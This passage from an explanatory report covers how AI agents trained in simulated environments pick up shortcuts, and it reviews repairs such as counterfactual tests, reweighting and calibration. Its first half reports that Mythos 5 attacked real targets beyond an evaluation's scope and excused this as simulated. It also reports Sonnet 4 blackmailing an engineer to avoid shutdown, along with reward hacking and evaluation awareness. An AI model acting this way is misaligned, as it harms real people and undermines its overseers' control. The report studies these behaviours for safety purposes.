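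If the excuse had helped Mythos 5 earn rewards, training should have made it more common, but its rate fell by more than three-quarters. Anthropic also measured a broader habit, *biased reasoning*, in which a model recognises a constraint but breaks it after arguing its way to a convenient conclusion. Mild forms occurred in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, and the rate fell or stayed about level during the training of all five models examined. In Mythos 5, only 0.5% of the flagged episodes used the excuse that the setting wasn't real, while the most common excuse, at 42%, was that the task's tests wouldn't check. Anthropic concludes that its environments don't appear to encourage biased reasoning directly, and it found no single root cause.

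The falling rates are weaker evidence against the hypothesis about simulation, because they include only bad conduct with a stated excuse. An agent could learn to assume that everything is simulated and still behave well. A more direct test would be to give a model the same ambiguous evidence at several stages of training and record how often it concluded that the setting was simulated.

The rates late in training also don't predict how the finished models behave. Opus 5 had a higher rate than Mythos 5 but did much better when Anthropic tested both for biased reasoning. The tests used 12 simulated scenarios, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5 about 4. The models trained on different mixes of environments, which makes any comparison between them uncertain.

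### Whether the assumption drove the behaviour

The models also had a simpler reason to think they were in a simulation, because their instructions said so and stated that they had no internet access. But only two of the four models described the internet as simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 also treated its targets as part of the exercise and never called them simulated. A general tendency to assume simulation can't explain what these last two models did.

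Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that a system was real by showing separate copies of the model each piece of tool output from the incident, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning in which it clearly made that judgment. The model's interpretation therefore depended on the context, including its instructions and its own earlier steps, and it hadn't learned to interpret everything as simulated.

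That interpretation also changed during the session. The researchers paused a copy of the session at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure later fell to nearly zero, then partly recovered towards the end. A growing commitment to the plan might produce this decline, which a fixed assumption from training wouldn't.

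The researchers edited the evidence and let the model continue from two points in the session. When they added signs that the target was real at the later point, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. This suggests that the model's talk of simulation was partly a justification for a plan it had already chosen.

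The assumption may still have had some effect, since a model that writes that a target might be real may consider it unlikely. When the researchers added a statement that the system was live and not a replica, Mythos 5 abandoned its original approach in every replay. In 22% of replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Another model in the incidents, which Anthropic uses only for research, responded more strongly to the content of its reasoning. When the researchers replayed it from the point where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never if they began with a statement that the internet was simulated. The assumption probably did affect this model's behaviour, although the test forced on it a conclusion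 it rarely reached by itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, investigated a similar incident in its own evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that real people were simulated. It also often took actions that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks.

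These replays were simulations, so the model's conclusion was true even when its reasons were bad. The same problem affects Anthropic's attempt to recreate the incidents using security exercises with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the setting as fake. The two newer models reached that conclusion less often and were less likely to act harmfully when they did.

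This pattern could come from an assumption that leads to harmful actions, but a model that had already settled on a harmful action might produce the same excuse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, the improvement might not carry over to real systems.

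### Rewarding agents for giving up

The strongest evidence that training affects biased reasoning comes from comparing two runs with the same starting point. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained one copy on a broader set of what it calls alignment environments. In one kind of environment, the designers block the solution to an ordinary task for a legitimate reason and reward the agent only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the block. The table shows the results on the 12 test scenarios.

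| Version | Mean biased-reasoning score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 5.2 | 6 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Copy with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

Both versions improved, so ordinary training reduced biased reasoning too. The broader set of environments produced about twice the improvement. Because the two versions share most of their training, this comparison is more informative than one between different models. However, it includes only one run of each kind, and a language model scored the results.

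The blocked tasks resemble the faulty computer tasks in which Mythos 5 had excused bad conduct as simulated. In both, the agent can't finish in the intended way, but the alignment environments reward it for stopping. These environments are also simulations, so they probably don't teach an agent that its surroundings are real. More likely, the agent learns to respect limits even in a simulation, so it does less harm if it wrongly assumes it is in one.

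Anthropic had used early versions of a few such environments to train one candidate for Mythos 5. It released a different candidate, trained without them, because employees found it more usable and the difference in alignment scores was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake.

In a further experiment, researchers deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored. In a simulation of another company's security incident, this model carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The cause was a faulty reward, not a spurious correlation, but the result shows that behavior learned in one set of environments can appear in another.

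### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

An earlier Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence about what models learn from scenarios that another model has written. It began with a known fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In some fictional workplaces, the model took seriously harmful actions to reach its goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tested it on three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model with an unethical way to achieve its goal, and found an average misconduct rate of 22%.

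Researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate them. In a second version, they instructed the model to consider its ethical obligations when answering, then removed the instruction before training. These answers more often explained why the model declined.

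The researchers also created a dataset called "difficult advice", in which a user asks the model for help with an ethical dilemma. The model has no goal of its own to protect and takes no actions, so these conversations look very different from the honeypots. The table gives dataset sizes in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct in the honeypots (%) |
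|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3 |
| The same, enlarged | About 85 million | About 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1 |

Training on the advice dataset achieved the same result as training on the largest set of scenarios that resembled the test, while using one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit that covers other kinds of misconduct. Training on the test-like scenarios didn't reduce misconduct on that kind of held-out audit.

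One explanation is that the model learned surface features of the generated scenarios. Every scenario gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the correct response was always to decline. A model could therefore learn to decline when a situation has that structure, without learning what makes the action wrong. That rule would work in the honeypots but fail in situations that looked different.

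Less similar data don't automatically help, however. A language model had rewritten each answer in the advice dataset to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, its written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misconduct rose to 19%, higher than the 15% from similar scenarios without added reasoning. The quality of the explanations therefore mattered at least as much as the difference in setting. The study has no comparison that changes only the scenarios' surface features, so it can't show how much of the failure came from them.

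Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them, though the two models also differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios so similar to a test makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common. Anthropic later wrote new simulated workplaces and again found concerning behaviour.

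#### Names and tools as accidental cues

Kutasov and colleagues also report that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI character had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The name should have no effect on whether sabotage is acceptable. The researchers suggest that safety training had improved the Claude character in particular, and that under another name the model partly reverted to what it had learned from other text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

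The presence of tools may have acted as a similar cue. Nearly all the environments Anthropic used to teach Claude 4 harmless behaviour were chats in which the model had no tools, while the honeypots required it to use them. The researchers added tool descriptions to some of the chats and varied the background instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged, and none of them needed the tools. Training on the altered chats reduced misconduct in the honeypots faster than the original chats did, by a small but significant amount. Because the background instructions also changed, the tools may not explain the whole effect.

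In both cases, the correlation probably came from the developer's choice of training examples. An audit that examined a generator's output one dataset at a time would miss this kind of correlation, because it appears only in a comparison of the safety examples with the rest of the training data.

### Other developers, and what outsiders can check

The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI among the companies that disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents in 2026. These disclosures show that the behaviour isn't confined to Claude, but an incident alone doesn't show what a model learned in training. AISI's tests allow a limited comparison between companies. In 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos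 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one of its 35 runs, or about 3%.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in simulated tests of other companies' models, though less prominently than in Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. If training in simulations were enough to cause the behaviour, the differences between models would probably be smaller, so something more specific to Mythos 5 must also have contributed. The missing alignment environments are one candidate.

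A company's own report can establish that a behaviour occurred, especially when the company publishes the record. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning. The company has already changed that interpretation once. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the behaviour mainly to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. By September, the company had decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

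The training episodes aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 0.025% figure or check whether a different classifier would change it. Anthropic places more confidence in comparisons that use the same automated grader than in absolute rates. The forked training run is such a comparison, so its result is more credible than the exact frequency of the excuse. Anthropic's admission that it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 is also fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a mistake.

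Outside reviewers can check only what they have access to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, relied solely on the earlier Anthropic report it assessed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. To review the incidents, METR has been given access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. If the access includes training records, METR could check whether the episodes in which Mythos 5 excused bad conduct as simulated earned above-average rewards. That would be a more direct test of whether training encouraged the excuse than the change in how often it appeared.

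## Tests on the trained policy, and repairs to the environment

A developer can test a trained policy by changing one attribute of a situation and checking whether the policy acts differently. This *counterfactual test* shows what the policy does, but not which part of training caused it. If the test finds a shortcut, the developer can repair the environment and train again.

### The counterfactual test

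For the refund agent, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect refund requests, preferably real ones, along with the right decision for each.
2. Make two versions of every request that are identical except that one arrives at 2 p.m. and the other at 2 a.m.
3. Run the policy on both versions from the same starting state, with the same random seed where possible.
4. Record whether the policy approves, refuses or checks, as well as the reward it earns.
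5. Repeat the test on a policy trained without the correlation, as a control.

A shortcut can be hard to detect from rewards alone. On an honest request, the policy that checks only at night earns 1 by day and 0.9 at night, so its reward barely changes even though its behaviour changes completely.

That policy changes its action on every pair, so a handful of requests would expose it. Weaker habits take many more runs. Suppose a policy refuses about half of all requests and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the 5% level. The number of runs needed for each version is

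n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 100 runs per version. The formula treats all runs as independent, but matched pairs can reduce the number. If the policy makes the same decision on both versions in 90% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference. Testing 50 attributes with the Bonferroni correction raises the unpaired figure for that difference to about 3,400 runs per version for each attribute. Even then, the tester would miss a shortcut that depends on two attributes together, such as weekend nights.

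### When an edit changes more than one attribute

If the environment is ordinary software, a program can change one timestamp in the database and leave everything else alone. Text and images are harder to edit this precisely. If a tester uses a generative model to change one attribute of a request, the model may change other things as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured this problem in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each review to reverse whether it began with a vowel and to change nothing else, but it also corrected the typing errors.

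One review that began with a vowel and contained errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the review again so that it began with a vowel, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference. Across the whole set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly wrong. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

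The method assumes that the model makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions. Correcting typing errors fits this assumption, but changes that come from the model's stereotypes may not. Suppose the model associates night with fraud. It might make the customer's story more suspicious when it moves a request to the night, and more innocent when it moves the request back. The second rewrite wouldn't cancel that change, so the test could wrongly attribute the model's association to the policy.

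The method also assumes that the unwanted changes simply add to or subtract from the score. A policy that makes yes-or-no decisions can easily violate this assumption. For example, if it refuses only night-time requests that contain typos, the test will find nothing because both rewrites will be free of typos. Reber and colleagues didn't test policies, so the method's accuracy on them is unknown.

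Testers can check for both problems by having people, or a program where possible, compare the two versions of each request in a sample. In a related test, Anthropic researchers edited Mythos 5's transcripts to change the evidence that a target was real.

#### Edited camera images

Researchers can test a robot's policy on edited images instead of making costly changes to the room. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image model to alter a robot's starting view in 12 ways, such as a blue table, red lighting or a person standing nearby. A second model discarded edits that didn't match the instruction. The researchers then used the policy's internal representation to measure how far each edited image was from familiar ones, and took the share of unfamiliar images as the predicted failure rate.

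More than 500 trials on a real robot tested the predictions. The average error in the predicted success rate was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. The method correctly predicted that one policy would cope much better with a person nearby than with a small change in table height. The change in table height lowered that policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%.

The edits changed the lighting without changing the shadows, and an object added to the images from two cameras didn't have a consistent shape. A more basic limit is that the method detects only unfamiliar scenes. If a policy had practised with both red and blue cups and learned to squeeze the red ones harder, both colours would be familiar, so the method would probably miss the shortcut.

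### ReCCoVER's search for critical states

An agent may take hundreds of steps in an episode, and testing every attribute at every step would be expensive. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, narrow the search to *critical states*. Let V(s) be the policy's estimate of the reward still to come from state *s*. A state is critical if

V(s) > V(s′)

for every state *s′* that the agent can reach with one action. These peaks usually come just before the agent collects a reward.

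ReCCoVER changes one feature at a time in each critical state. It keeps a change only if the resulting state is unusual, as measured by the novelty score 1/√n, where *n* is the number of times the state appears in a record of the agent's behaviour. States that don't appear score 1. The researchers required a score above 0.9, which excludes any state that appears more than once, since a state that appears twice scores 0.71.

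A policy might fail in an altered state because it relied on a spurious correlation, or because the change made the task impossible. To distinguish these cases, ReCCoVER trains another network with different features hidden in different episodes, so that it learns a separate policy for each set of visible features. If the original policy fails but a policy that can't see a certain feature succeeds in the same state, the task was possible and that feature is a likely source of the failure.

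The researchers tried this in two small simulations. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger whose description usually predicts the destination. Scrambling the destination during training forced the policy to rely on the description. In the second, a car approaches a traffic light behind another car. Scrambling the colour of the light made the policy learn to copy the car ahead.

| | Taxi | Traffic light |
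|---|---|---|
| Critical states | 16 | 2 |
| Average number of altered versions per state | 8.81 | 14 |
| States where ReCCoVER found a problem | 4 | 1 |
| After retraining with better features | 0 | 0 |

ReCCoVER found four problem states in the taxi task, all when the taxi was about to drop the passenger off. It found none at pick-up, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In the traffic task, the problem appeared when the car ahead drove through a red light and the agent followed it.

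These results show that the method can find a planted shortcut and identify where that shortcut does harm, but scaling the method up would be difficult. The taxi task has five features, so there are 32 possible sets of visible features, and the researchers tried four. With 50 features, there would be more than 10¹⁵ sets. The researchers also worked out by hand which parts of the task needed different features.

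Choosing critical states from the policy's own estimates is also risky because those estimates may rely on a shortcut too. In CoinRun, a search based on the critic's estimates would have covered the end wall but might have missed the places where the agent ran past a coin.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

ReCCoVER doesn't require anyone to name the suspicious attribute, but it needs the environment described as a list of separate features, and conversations and web pages don't come in that form. A *sparse autoencoder* can supply such a list by breaking down a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

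Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to search text for unexpected correlations. They pass each document through a separate "reader" model, record which of about 61,500 labelled features appear, and calculate how strongly each pair of features goes together. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −ln P(i, j).

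The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that only ever appear together. In the refund simulation, 20% of requests are fraudulent, 24% come at night, and 16% are both, so fraud and night have a score of 0.66. Among real-world requests, their score is 0. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.6 in one search, which would have picked out this pair if the autoencoder had a feature for each concept.

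The method discards pairs whose labels have similar meanings, in order to skip obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". This could also discard stereotypes, such as a correlation between "nurse" and "woman", if the model that compares the labels rates those two words as similar.

The researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The autoencoder method recovered the correlations, but a language model that read the same collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

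#### A correlation that a language model learned from generated data

Jiang, Sun and colleagues then searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. They found that mathematical prompts were correlated with hope in the answers, because a data-generating model had followed an instruction to include the sentence "I hope it is correct" as part of the format of its solutions.

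The researchers wrote new prompts that varied five features and gave them to Tulu-3. The model had learned to produce the sentence, especially when a question had several parts and mentioned a character. It sometimes did so even for programming questions with these features, where the sentence was irrelevant. A comparable model from the family that Tulu-3 was built on never produced it.

This is one of the few cases where a correlation has been traced from generated data to a trained model's behaviour, and nobody planted it for the experiment. The sentence is harmless, and Tulu-3 learned it by imitation rather than by acting in an environment. But the same procedure could be used to search a customer-service simulator's saved conversations for correlations, and counterfactual tests could then show which ones a policy had learned.

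#### Comparing two models

*Model diffing* compares how two models behave. A developer could use it to compare a policy before and after training in a simulation, without knowing what to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on pairs of models with known differences. Both methods collected answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then one used a language model to describe the differences and the other used a sparse autoencoder.

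Both methods detected one of the two trained-in behaviours, one model's harmful advice, even though this difference appeared in only 3.4% of the test prompts. Neither detected the other model's learned assumption that its user was female, because the assumption didn't show in that model's answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internal activations might have revealed it.

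The missed behaviour is closer to what a generated environment might teach, since an assumption about a person can influence a model's output without being stated in it. Comparing averages could also miss a policy that training had made stricter with one group of customers and more lenient with another, because its overall refusal rate might not change. The developer would have to compare the models separately for different kinds of customers, which again requires some idea of which attributes matter.

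Like the audits, methods based on autoencoders can raise false alarms, and the problem is larger here because 61,500 features form nearly 1.9 billion pairs. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a formal way to limit false alarms. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in toy models, an autoencoder can blend features that are correlated in its training data. An autoencoder trained on a simulator's output might therefore merge fraud and night into one feature, and the correlation would no longer appear as a pair. Jiang, Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by using an autoencoder trained on unrelated conversations.

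### Assigning attributes at random

Once developers know which attribute is responsible, they can set that attribute with a program instead of leaving it to the language model. Before each request is written, the program decides whether it will be fraudulent and separately draws the time of day, with a 20% chance of night. The language model receives both facts and writes the rest. The time then gives no information about fraud, and the best policy is to check every request.

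The program has to assign both of the correlated variables. If it assigned only the demographics of simulated patients, the generator could still produce stereotyped behaviour to match, as it did in the HIV study.

Even when the model is told both whether a case is fraud and what time it happens, it can write some combinations differently from others. For example, it might make frauds obvious at night and subtle by day. Adding the time after the model has written the story would prevent this, but could produce contradictions, such as a message sent at 3 a.m. in which a customer says a lunchtime delivery has just arrived.

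Independent draws also remove true correlations. Suppose 80% of real frauds and 10% of honest requests come from new accounts. This is the same pattern that the simulation wrongly had for time of day, so an agent that checked only new accounts would earn 0.936 per request in reality. If the program drew account age independently of whether the request was fraudulent, the agent would learn to ignore it, check everything and earn 0.9. To keep the true correlation, the program would have to draw account age from its real distribution for each kind of request, which requires reliable data about fraud.

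The evidence that random assignment works comes mainly from environments that programmers wrote, such as CoinRun and the fruit experiment by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues. The method takes few resources to run, but it is hard to know which attributes to assign and how often each should occur.

### Reweighting generated episodes

A developer who has already generated the requests can correct their frequencies without writing new ones. Each episode receives the weight

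w = P_ref / P_gen,

which is its probability in reality divided by its probability in the simulation. Training then multiplies the episode's influence by that weight.

| Kind of request | Number generated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, night | 160 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Fraud, day | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Honest, night | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Honest, day | 720 | 0.89 | 640 |

The weighted numbers match reality, so the time of day no longer predicts fraud. The cost is that a few episodes now have a large influence. The *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted episodes would give the same precision, is

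(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ 650.

The 1,000 requests therefore give about as much information as 650. The loss is greater among the frauds, where 200 requests give about as much information as 62. The 40 daytime frauds carry four-fifths of the total weight for fraud, so anything unusual about those 40 stories counts four times as much. If 30 of them involved phones, for instance, the agent could learn to use phones as a new shortcut. Generating more daytime frauds would be safer than giving the existing ones more weight.

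Like an adaptive curriculum, reweighting can't supply cases that the generator never writes. It also becomes less efficient when a simulator makes many choices during an episode, because the weights multiply. If each choice has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, 1,000 episodes with ten independent choices each have an effective sample size of about 107.

A developer needs to know the attribute and its real frequencies to calculate any of these weights. The refund example shows that the arithmetic removes the correlation, but it isn't evidence of how well a trained agent would respond.

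### Rewarding an agent for surprising data

An agent can also look for evidence against the correlations it has learned. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) uses a small grid world in which an agent eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests. The food and keys are arranged so that the agent usually has a key when it eats. A causal model trained on the agent's experience incorrectly represents having a key as a cause of better health.

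To correct the model, the agent needs to use up its key and then eat. The researchers encouraged this by temporarily replacing the normal reward with one for making the model wrong:

R = Σ (f_i − f̂_i)²,

where f_i is the actual value of feature *i* and f̂_i is the model's prediction. They trained an agent on this reward, added its experience to the data, fitted the model again and repeated the process. They also tried rewards that targeted one suspected connection or one feature at a time.

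Agents that moved at random or followed the normal reward very rarely gathered enough evidence to correct the model. Agents with the new rewards did so more often. In the small grid where the researchers compared all three versions, rewarding overall prediction error worked best because it didn't require the researchers to choose the right feature to investigate. Correcting the model this way takes extra experience, up to 8,000 episodes in that grid and 50,000 in a larger one.

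Volodin and colleagues measured whether the model contained the correct causes, but didn't test whether an agent using it would behave better. They also chose the features by hand, so the key had to be among those features even though nobody had to identify it as the source of the error.

The method can correct a false belief only if the environment contains evidence against it. The grid world contains such evidence because its rules let an agent eat without a key. In the refund simulation, 67% of night-time requests are fraudulent, so an agent could explore indefinitely and still find that night predicts fraud. If a language model generates the results of the agent's actions during exploration, the model's associations may shape those results too. The method is therefore better suited to policy confounding, where the environment is accurate but the agent sees only part of it on its usual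 path.

### Calibrating a simulator to real data

*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) uses real observations to correct the simulator. A language model first writes the simulator's code from a description of, for example, a hospital that admits and discharges patients. An algorithm then adjusts numbers in the code, such as the arrival rate, until the simulated results resemble the observations. The system describes any remaining differences in words, and the language model revises the code accordingly.

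The researchers tested G-Sim on three systems. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and true outcomes, where lower is better. It includes two ways of adjusting the numbers. *Evolutionary search* looks for the single best set, while *simulation-based inference* estimates how plausible different sets are.

| Simulator | COVID-19 | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
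| Neural network (transformer) trained only on data | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| Language model's first version | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
| First version with adjusted numbers | 0.47 | 9.89 | 103 |
| G-Sim with evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| G-Sim with simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

Calibration clearly helped in the COVID-19 task. In the supply chain task, the differences between the language model's versions were no larger than the variation between runs. In the hospital task, only simulation-based inference made a large difference, so access to real data doesn't guarantee an accurate simulator.

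The researchers also used G-Sim to choose a hospital policy. The policy had the correct number of extra beds, 2,500, but started a lockdown on day 15 instead of day 10. Its reported total cost was 32,703, about 12% more than the best policy's 29,274. Beds and the lockdown account for 25,400 of the cost in both cases. The rest is the number of patients without a bed, which is 7,303 under G-Sim's policy and 3,874 under the best one. A simulator can therefore lead to a policy that is close to the best on total cost but leaves almost twice as many patients without a bed.

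All three "real" systems were simulators that the researchers had designed, so the true answers were available for comparison. The experiments also measured overall accuracy and didn't look for a particular spurious correlation.

Calibration can reveal a spurious correlation that nobody suspected, as long as the real data include the relevant attribute and the measure of fit covers it. If a shop records the time of each request and whether it was fraudulent, comparing those records with the simulation would reveal the mismatch in fraud at night. But adjusting the simulator's numbers can't correct habits in a simulated customer's wording, and the shop's records may have their own biases.

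### Mixing several generators

Developers could also use several generators. Suppose half the refund requests come from the original generator and half from one that timestamps 20% of both fraudulent and honest requests at night. Then 12.8% of daytime requests are fraudulent. This is above the 10% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the best policy is to check every request, even though the time of day still predicts fraud.

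If the second generator instead dates 70% of frauds and 10% of honest requests at night, only 6.5% of daytime requests in the mixture are fraudulent. The best policy still skips the daytime checks, so the second generator adds variety without removing the shortcut. Models trained on similar text could well produce similar correlations, which would also leave little difference between generators for invariance methods to use.

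An agent might also learn to tell the generators apart by their writing style, as the robot policy learned to identify its task from the camera angle. It could then skip daytime checks only for requests that read like the original generator's, so its behaviour with real customers would depend on which generator their messages resembled.

None of the experiments discussed here trains a policy on a mixture of generators and measures its shortcuts.

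### Adding examples where the policy is weak

Majumdar and colleagues used their predictions to decide which new demonstrations to collect. They recorded about 100 in each of the three conditions they expected to cause the most trouble: blue lighting, a blue table and a different table height. This took about an hour per condition. They then trained the policy further on a mix of 80% old data and 20% new.

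The policy's success rate in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its previous level. With other lighting and table colours, for which the researchers hadn't collected new examples, it rose to between two and five times its previous level. This suggests that developers may not need to cover every value of an attribute to make a policy less sensitive to it.

The researchers had to list the possible conditions, but they didn't have to know which ones would cause failures. The demonstrations took place in a real room, so the experiment doesn't show that generated examples would work as well. The camera views that Xing and colleagues redrew provide some evidence that generated examples can help.

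### What each repair requires

| Repair | Must developers know the attribute? | Evidence discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | Planted correlations and hand-written environments |
| Reweighting | Yes, with its real frequencies | Calculation only |
| Rewarding surprising data | No, but it must be among the listed features | Correlation built into a hand-written grid world |
| Calibration with G-Sim | No, but the real data must include it | Simulators written by a language model |
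| Mixing generators | No | Calculation only |
| Adding examples where the policy is weak | Only a list of possible attributes | Real robot demonstrations, and planted correlations with edited images |

G-Sim is the only repair here that researchers have tested on environments written by a generative model, and they didn't train an agent in those environments. Researchers could use the Tulu-3 data to test a repair on a correlation that nobody planted for an experiment. They could remove "I hope it is correct" from the generated solutions, train the model again and give it the same new prompts. They could also remove the sentence from only some of the solutions, to find out how many exceptions it takes before the model stops linking the sentence to questions with several parts.
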